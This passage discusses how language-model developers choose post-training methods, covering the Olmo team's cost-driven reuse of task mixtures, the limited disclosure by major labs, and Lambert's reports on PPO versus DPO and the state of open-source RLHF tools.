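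Even developers who publish their methods can't test every alternative. The Olmo team found reinforcement learning experiments too long and expensive for that, and reused the 7-billion-parameter model's mixture of training tasks for the 32-billion-parameter one. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 share many researchers, so their similar pipelines are not independent evidence for putting DPO before reinforcement learning.

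OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they train their best models, so any of them could be using reward-model ensembles. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had released the data used after pre-training. Lambert wrote in 2024 that people in industry had privately told him PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", without specifying which tests they meant. He also reported that some prominent researchers considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. Developers outside the big companies may therefore have preferred DPO partly because they could get it to work.
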